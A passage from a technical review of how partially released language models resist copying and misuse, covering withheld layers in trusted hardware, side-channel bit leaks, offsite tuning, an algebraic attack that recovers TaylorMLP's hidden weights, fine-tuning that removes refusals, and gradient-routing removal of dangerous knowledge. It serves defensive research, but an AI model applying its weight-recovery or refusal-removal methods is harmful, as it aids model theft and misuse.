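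Limiting the number of queries might not help much. A feed-forward part processes one vector for each token, so 28.5 million queries amount to 28.5 million tokens of ordinary use, or 28,500 documents of 1,000 tokens each. A business customer could easily reach that. However, the attack's inputs would look unusual because they are systematic variations of the same vectors. Shi and Fu suggest watching for such patterns, but they didn't test how well this works.

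### Scattered bits from every layer

Some leaks depend little on the order of the layers. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) used a weakness in computer memory to infer individual bits of a model's weights while the model ran on a shared machine. In a ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights, it recovered about 90% of the top bits across nearly all 21 layers. The top bit is the most informative because it shows which half of the possible range a weight lies in.

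They then trained a replica on 4,096 labelled images, about 8% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while keeping its weights within the ranges that the leaked bits allowed. The target model's accuracy was 93.2%.

| What leaked | Time to collect | Replica's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the architecture | – | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Roughly half of the top bits | 3.9 days | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| More of the top bits | 7.8 days | 85.4% | 87.0% |
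| About 90% of the top bits | 10.4 days | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| The same, plus many lower bits | 17.3 days | 89.2% | 90.6% |

The top bits in the fourth row make up about 11.5% of the model's bits, but they closed 78% of the accuracy gap between the target and a replica trained without any leaked weights. Another week of collecting lower bits added half a percentage point. The first half of the top bits raised the replica's accuracy by about four points, and most of the second half raised it by another twelve.

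For VGG-11, the top bits raised the replica's accuracy from 70.9% to 79.8%, and the lower bits raised it to 84.7%. The target's accuracy was 90.0%. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a larger network's replica rose from 32.8% to about 59%, roughly ten points below the target. As in the power analysis experiment, the comparison was with training from random weights, so the leak might have been less useful to an attacker who started from a public image network.

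These results show that a rough idea of every weight can be enough for a good replica, but they don't rank the layers, since the leak covered them all about equally. Someone who protects a model by encrypting a few layers in ordinary memory would have to consider how much an attacker could learn from the others. Choosing among layers doesn't help if the whole model stays in shared memory. To test which layers matter, an experiment could give the attacker the same number of bits from either the first half of the network or the second.

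### Starting a student from a teacher's layers

Research on model compression compares early and late layers more directly. Researchers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and often start the student with some of the teacher's layers. An attacker who has stolen those layers and can query the target is in much the same position.

*How to Distill your BERT* (Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2023) compared students that started from the teacher's lower layers with students that started from its higher ones. Those that started from the lower layers did considerably better when they learned a specific task by matching the teacher's outputs or internal vectors. The difference reached 17.8 percentage points on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. The choice of starting layers made little difference when students learned to match the teacher's attention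 patterns instead.

The two-layer example from the beginning suggests why lower layers help more. A copied first layer produces correct features from the start of training, while a copied late layer needs features that the student doesn't yet produce. Matching the attention patterns gives the student much more information about what each layer should do, which may make up for poor initialization. Attackers rarely see a target's attention patterns, so the results for learning from outputs are more relevant to them.

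These students have fewer layers than their teachers, so layers taken from near the top of a teacher have to work much closer to the input. A thief building a full-sized replica could leave stolen late layers in their original place and train new layers underneath. That might make late layers more useful to a thief than to a student, although the experiments by Huang and colleagues with random early layers give little reason to expect it.

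The lower layers' advantage also doesn't make them the best ones to withhold. BERT is public, and a student that started from its lower layers might do nearly as well as one that started from the fine-tuned teacher's.

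## Choosing which parts of a model to withhold from release

A developer deciding what to release usually has aims besides preventing copying, such as recovering its training costs, stopping harmful use, letting customers adapt the model, or letting them keep their data on their own machines. The best parts to withhold depend on the aim, and some of these aims conflict.

Huang and colleagues designed SOLID for customers such as hospitals, which can't send their data to an outside service. A developer without such customers could protect its investment by keeping every weight on its own servers and selling access.

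### Aims that conflict

Withholding a few layers does little to prevent misuse. A customer with a working TEE can run the whole model and fine-tune the exposed layers. Someone could use harmful examples to train away the model's refusals as easily as a hospital could train it on medical ones. In SOLID's tests, fine-tuning with the early layers withheld performed within 4% of fine-tuning the whole model. Defenses that developers add after training don't help much either. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, estimate that the best ones survive only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when independent testers attack them.

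A developer gets more control if the withheld layers run on its own server, because it can refuse service to a customer who breaks the rules. But the customer must then send data to that server. This data is the text itself if the server holds the first layers, or internal vectors if it holds later ones, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the text from those vectors. Casper and colleagues note that security research on split models has mostly dealt with this risk to users and much less with theft of the private layers.

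The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes a similar conflict for fully open weights. People who run a model on their own computers don't have to share data with its developer, which matters in health care and finance, but the developer also can't see how they use the model. A TEE on the customer's machine keeps the data local too, so the developer can't see how the model is used there either.

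### What withholding costs the customer

Huang and colleagues measured how well customers could adapt Llama2-7B to maths with different numbers of early layers withheld. As the number rose from one to five, about a sixth of all layers, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 29% to 21%, a relative drop of more than a quarter. Withholding most of the model can lower scores much more. On legal tasks, the 7B models scored 35% higher under SOLID than under schemes that withhold at least four fifths of the weights, although for Phi-2 the difference was only 1%.

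The position of the withheld layers had little effect on accuracy after fine-tuning, but it does affect how much work the protected hardware (TEE) has to do. To adjust a layer, training works backwards from the model's output through every later layer. If the TEE holds only the first layers, the customer can do all of this on an ordinary graphics processor. The TEE's output for a given text never changes, so the customer can also store it and reuse it whenever training returns to that text. If the TEE holds the last layers, it has to take part in every training step and pass gradients back to the exposed layers, which takes longer and gives an attacker more information.

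Withholding part of a model also makes it slower to use. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token must pass through every layer, so an answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 calls to the withheld part. If each exchange with a distant server takes 50 milliseconds, the exchanges alone add 50 seconds. Casper and colleagues consider this overhead a basic limitation of splitting a model between a customer and a server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the same machine avoids the network delay but runs its layers slowly.

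They also discuss two ways to release a model with all its layers. A developer could tie the model to approved hardware, but this requires specialised chips that many users don't have. The developer could also encrypt the model so that computers can run it without decrypting it, but current systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Llama2-7B.

### Releasing the outer layers and a rough middle

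If customers only need to adapt the model, they may not need a working copy of it at all. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, proposed giving them just enough to do the training:

1. The owner releases the model's first and last layers unchanged, together with a compressed version of the middle, called the emulator.
2. The customer fine-tunes the outer layers on private data and leaves the emulator as it is.
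3. The customer returns the outer layers, and the owner puts them around the true middle.

The customer's data stays private, and the owner never shares the model's original middle layers. Xiao and colleagues made the emulator by keeping evenly spaced layers from the middle and dropping the rest. For OPT-1.3B, a language model with 24 layers, they released the first two and last two layers and built the emulator from eight of the 20 in between. They then trained the emulator to imitate the output of the original 20.

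For the method to work, the returned layers must improve the full model and make it nearly as good as if the owner had fine-tuned all of it. The full model must also beat the version the customer holds, or the customer would have no reason to come back.

These requirements pull against each other. The emulator must resemble the true middle closely enough to guide the training of the outer layers, but not so closely that the customer can simply keep it. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, turn this trade-off into a score for each change δ that compression makes to a set of weights:

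‖Hδ‖₁ − λ g·δ.

Here g is the gradient of the loss, and H contains the loss's second derivatives. The first term estimates how much the compression disturbs the gradients used in training, and the second estimates how much it raises the emulator's loss. λ sets the balance between them. Their method looks for the compression with the lowest score. Unlike the original, it needs no training to make the emulator.

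*ScaleOT* (2024) describes another successor, which replaces the less important middle layers with small modules. A method called CRaSh removes layers and repeats the remaining ones in their place. Yao and colleagues compared all four methods on OPT-1.3B by average score on eight question-answering tests.

| Method | Customer's version after fine-tuning | Full model with the returned layers | Difference |
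|---|---|---|---|
| Original offsite tuning | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 |
| *ScaleOT* | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.7 |
| CRaSh | 43.6 | 48.4 | 4.8 |
| GradOT | 45.0 | 49.8 | 4.8 |

The full model scored 42.5 before any fine-tuning and 49.9 when the owner fine-tuned it directly. Offsite tuning therefore adapts the model well, but in all four cases it also gives the customer a model that scores higher on these tests than the owner's original did before fine-tuning.

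GradOT's emulator performs very badly when the customer receives it, averaging 27.3, and Yao and colleagues also count this as protection. But fine-tuning raised the average to 45.0, so the low starting score protected very little.

The method may protect larger models better. For LLaMA-7B, the customer's version scored 52.1 and the full model scored 58.2. For LLaMA-13B, the customer's version averaged about 44 on four of the tests, and the full model averaged about 53.

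These differences measure how good the customer's version is after ordinary fine-tuning, but not how good a determined attacker could make it. The attacker would have the true outer layers and an emulator trained to approximate the middle ones, which is a much better starting point than random weights. If the owner then sold access to the adapted model, the attacker could train the emulator on that model's answers. Offsite tuning exposes both of the parts that SOLID and DarkneTZ try to hide. It also relies on language models still working after losing many middle layers, so withholding those layers may not protect the model well.

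### Defining a secure release

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, argue that the field needs definitions like those in cryptography. They define security through games between an owner and an attacker. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic resources can win with more than a negligible advantage. They propose three games:

- Weight recovery. The attacker receives the released version and tries to produce the original weights, within a small error.
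- Efficient inference. Some schemes deliberately make the released version slow, so that serious users will pay for the original. The attacker tries to get the same outputs with less computation than the released version needs.
- Indistinguishability. The attacker receives two different models trained on the same data, along with a release made from one of them, and tries to tell which one it came from. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the attacker's advantage is 2|p − ½|, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for certainty.

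Yang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about cost, a scheme that is secure in either of the other games is also secure against weight recovery. Preventing weight recovery is therefore the weakest of the three guarantees. Yang and colleagues call it too weak to be useful in practice, except for showing that a scheme is broken.

None of these games suits a model with some layers withheld. Such a release always fails the indistinguishability test, because the attacker can compare the exposed layers with the same layers in the two candidates. It could pass the weight recovery test and still not prevent copying, because a replica can work well with different weights. The efficient inference game is about speed rather than resistance to copying.

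A better definition for this case would compare two attackers with the same budget:

gain = S(exposed layers, public models, queries) − S(public models, queries),

where S is the best score that any attack can reach with those resources. If the gain is close to zero, the exposed layers haven't helped anyone copy the model. An owner can't calculate S exactly, because that would mean trying every possible attack. A weak attack in the first term makes a split look safer than it is, and a weak attack in the second makes it look more dangerous.

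### How TaylorMLP failed

TaylorMLP, the scheme proposed in *Taylor Unswift*, hides part of each feed-forward network behind an approximation. Yang and colleagues used it to test their definitions. Let z be the vector of numbers that reaches the activation function, Act, before the layer adds its bias b. Output number i is then

yᵢ = Wᵢ · Act(z + b) + cᵢ.

The owner wants to hide Wᵢ, b and cᵢ. It chooses a typical point z₀ and publishes that point along with a series of coefficients,

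Θᵢ,ₙ = Wᵢ ⊙ Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!,

where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of the activation function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. (The coefficient for n = 0 also includes cᵢ.) Users multiply each coefficient by the matching power of z − z₀ and add up the results. This is a Taylor series, and it gives approximately the right output without using the secret weights directly. It also takes up to eight times as long, which is deliberate.

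Each coefficient mixes an unknown weight with an unknown bias. But the same weight appears in every coefficient of the series, so it cancels when the attacker divides one by another:

1!Θᵢ,₁ / (2!Θᵢ,₂) = Act′(z₀ + b) / Act″(z₀ + b).

Suppose the activation function squares its input, so its first derivative at x is 2x and its second is 2. If the secret weight is 3 and z₀ + b is 2, the owner publishes Θ₁ = 3 × 4 = 12 and Θ₂ = 3 × 2 / 2 = 3. The attacker computes Θ₁ / (2Θ₂) = 12 / 6 = 2. This is the ratio of the first derivative to the second, which equals x for this function, so z₀ + b must be 2. The first derivative there is 4, so the secret weight is 12 / 4 = 3.

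Real activation functions need a numerical solver, but the method is the same. Yang and colleagues tried it on six models, from OPT-125M to Llama2-13B, and recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1%. Recovery for the largest model took under ten minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor and cost about 22 cents. The few failures came from rounding errors.

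The random-weight attack in *Taylor Unswift* produced a poor replica, but that result doesn't show how well the scheme would withstand an attacker who used algebra.

Yang and colleagues conclude that TaylorMLP fails in all three games. Their argument for efficient inference has a small gap, because they assume in their proof that recovering the weights takes much less time than running the slow version once. A ten-minute recovery could easily take longer than generating one short answer. In practice this hardly matters, since the attacker only has to recover the weights once and can then run the fast model repeatedly.

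An owner can't repair a broken protection scheme after releasing the model. It can protect its next model differently, but people who downloaded the old one can still extract its weights. Yang and colleagues therefore want designers to state exactly what an attacker has and what the scheme must prevent, prove what they can from accepted assumptions, and then try to break the scheme before anyone uses it.

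### Removing a dangerous capability

A developer worried about misuse wants to withhold dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but doesn't mind if people copy most of the others. Withholding layers by depth doesn't suit this goal, because each layer contributes to many abilities and the rest of the model needs it to run. The developer can instead collect the dangerous knowledge in particular weights during training and delete those weights before release.

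*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic technique. Normally, every training example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on what the example is about, so that a chosen part of the network learns a chosen subject.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of this and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In every transformer block they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. Training then followed three rules:

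- On articles labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change.
- On some articles labelled as other subjects, the reserved weights are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On all remaining articles, training is normal.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero for good.

The third rule matters because labels are never complete, and an article about a medical subject may contain a lot of biology. Data filtering, which leaves out labelled articles, does not remove such passages. With gradient routing, the reserved weights already store some knowledge of biology, so they tend to absorb what the model learns from unlabelled biology too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. The rest of the model learned only as much from about 144 million tokens of unlabelled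 Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, less than 1% as many.

The removal was also fairly hard to undo. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the Wikipedia model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost the subject. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had "unlearned" biology after normal training needed only 50. The method required about 5% to 6% more computation for the same general performance.

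Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put each subject in its own removable module. Their method, GRAM, adds several small feed-forward modules to every block, beside the main one:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

E₁, the main module, always runs. Each other module handles one subject, and the developer turns it on or off by setting its m to 1 or 0. One 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

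The results are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. When only half the training data had labels, GRAM reduced the ratio on removed subjects to 0.60, while data filtering reduced it only to 0.85. With complete labels, the two methods gave similar results in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Filtering needs five training runs to produce five versions of a model, while GRAM needs one.

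Much of predicting any text is predicting ordinary language, so a ratio of 0.60 is not necessarily a failure. In a test on children's stories, a model never trained on one category of story still reached 0.65 on it, and GRAM with that category's module removed reached 0.61. It would be more useful to know whether the model can still help someone do something dangerous, but Roland and Shilov instead measured how well their models predict text.

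Roland and colleagues let their attackers fine-tune on only about half a million tokens, and they expect that a larger effort would restore some of the removed ability, even in a model trained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could also paste the missing information into the prompt.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the approach to larger models, and to unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge. The models have 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning.

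If a developer removes a module instead of withholding layers, the released model runs by itself, without a TEE or a call to a server for each token, and the customer can keep all data on its own machines. The removable weights are a small part of every block, so it doesn't matter whether early or late layers are harder to replace. However, the developer has to plan for this before training, so the method, like TEESlice, can't protect a model that already exists.

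Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the dangerous modules and release the rest, while trusted users get the complete model through an interface. An attacker could then try to copy the deleted modules by training new ones on the complete model's answers about virology. The attacker would already have the exact main model and know where the missing weights go, and those weights would be only a small part of the network. Roland and colleagues tested fine-tuning on virology text, but not this attack. A developer who plans to offer both versions should test the attack before releasing the open one.

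### Partial release and degrees of openness

Governments already treat openness as a matter of degree. NTIA describes structured access, in which vetted researchers might receive weights that the public can't get, and staged release, in which a developer shares more over time and watches for problems at each stage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also describes a continuum from fully closed to fully open.

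Casper and colleagues place split models on this scale. They don't count split models as open-weight, because users can't run them independently, but suggest that a split could be a stage before full release. If problems appeared, the developer could stop running the withheld part. The developer couldn't take back the released layers, though, so this works only while no one can replace the withheld ones.

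They also say that attackers have the advantage when the private part of a small model is small. They say the first studies of split language models hadn't measured how the position of the split affects theft, but Huang and colleagues had, though only for attackers who started from random weights.

The UK AI Security Institute considers two other tools among the most important for preventing misuse. One is to keep harmful material out of the training data. In a study with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defenses added after training. The other is a full-access audit, in which testers fine-tune the model to see how dangerous it could become. An audit of a split model should do this with the withheld part running, since customers would be using the model that way.

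NTIA judges open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology such as search engines. A developer can judge a split the same way by asking what the exposed layers would give an attacker beyond the public models they already have.

### Two developers test a split

Suppose two owners each keep the first two of their model's 32 layers in a trusted execution environment (TEE). One is a small firm that fine-tuned a public language model on its archive of contract reviews, and the other is a large laboratory that trained its model in secret. Both want to sell copies that law firms can run and adapt on their own machines. Before any customer gets the model, each owner should decide how good a replica it could tolerate, then attack its own model to see whether a better one can be made.

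#### The firm that fine-tuned a public model

The firm should assume that the attacker has the public base model. It can run three tests, all scored on real contract work:

1. Put the base model's first two layers into the gap and run the replica without any training.
2. Train that replica on as many of the target's answers as a customer could collect.
3. Train the complete base model on the same answers, without using any of the exposed layers.

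The first test takes very little time, and if the replica works well, the firm can stop there. Otherwise it should compare the results of the other two. In an invented example, the target scores 80, the replica from the second test scores 78, and the base model from the third scores 62. The exposed layers then account for 16 of the 18 points that separate the target from an ordinary copy an attacker could make through queries, so the firm shouldn't trust this split.

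Using the TEE for the last two layers instead probably wouldn't help, since the attacker would still have 30 fine-tuned layers. The firm could keep the whole model on its own server, if its customers would accept that, or start again with an approach like TEESlice, so that everything learned from its archive is in a small protected adapter.

If the firm withheld an adapter, it would also have to protect the numbers passed between the adapter and the public model. *VeilTune* (2026) examines protocols in which a data owner helps train a private adapter for a public model without seeing the adapter itself. Each protocol reveals some intermediate values, and those from a single training step were enough to copy the adapter. On RTE, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, the copies agreed with the original on 82.9% to 93.0% of inputs, compared with at most 72.4% for a model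 the attacker could train locally. On three easier tasks, the local model already agreed on up to 92.2% of inputs, which left less room for the copies to improve on it. The protocols' security proofs remain valid because they allow those values to be revealed. The firm should therefore check which values a proof does not protect.

#### The laboratory that trained in secret

The laboratory should start by repeating the random-weight attacks that Huang and colleagues tried, and then add the following:

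- Train the missing layers to match the vectors that leave the TEE, then train the whole replica on the target's answers.
- Take the first layers of the best public model that uses the same tokeniser, connect them to the exposed layers, and train the result.
- Send unusual inputs to the TEE and look for weights that algebra can recover, as it did with TaylorMLP.
- As a control, train the best public model on the target's answers without the exposed layers.

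A customer could realistically collect enough data for these attacks. Generating ten tokens a second for a year puts about 315 million tokens through the trusted execution environment (TEE), and the largest attack by Huang and colleagues used at most 256 million. The laboratory should score its replicas on long problems and written answers.

If no attack that uses the exposed layers beats the control, withholding two early layers is a reasonable choice. The laboratory then has to find out whether law firms can still adapt the model well enough. If an attack does beat the control, withholding more layers may help, but it will probably make adaptation less effective, so the laboratory should repeat both measurements each time it withholds another layer.

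The split also limits what the laboratory can publish later. If it releases the base version of the model, or an early checkpoint, attackers get close substitutes for the missing layers, and the laboratory is in the same position as the small firm. Similarly, if the first version keeps the first two layers secret and an update fine-tuned from it keeps the last two secret, a customer with both could replace the layers missing from each with those from the other. The laboratory should therefore withhold the same layers in every version.

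None of this would stop a customer from misusing the model. If the laboratory is worried about that, it needs to filter its training data or build removable modules before it trains, and then let testers fine-tune the result. It should also repeat the test with borrowed layers before each release and whenever a strong public model with the same tokeniser appears, because it can't recall the layers that customers already have.
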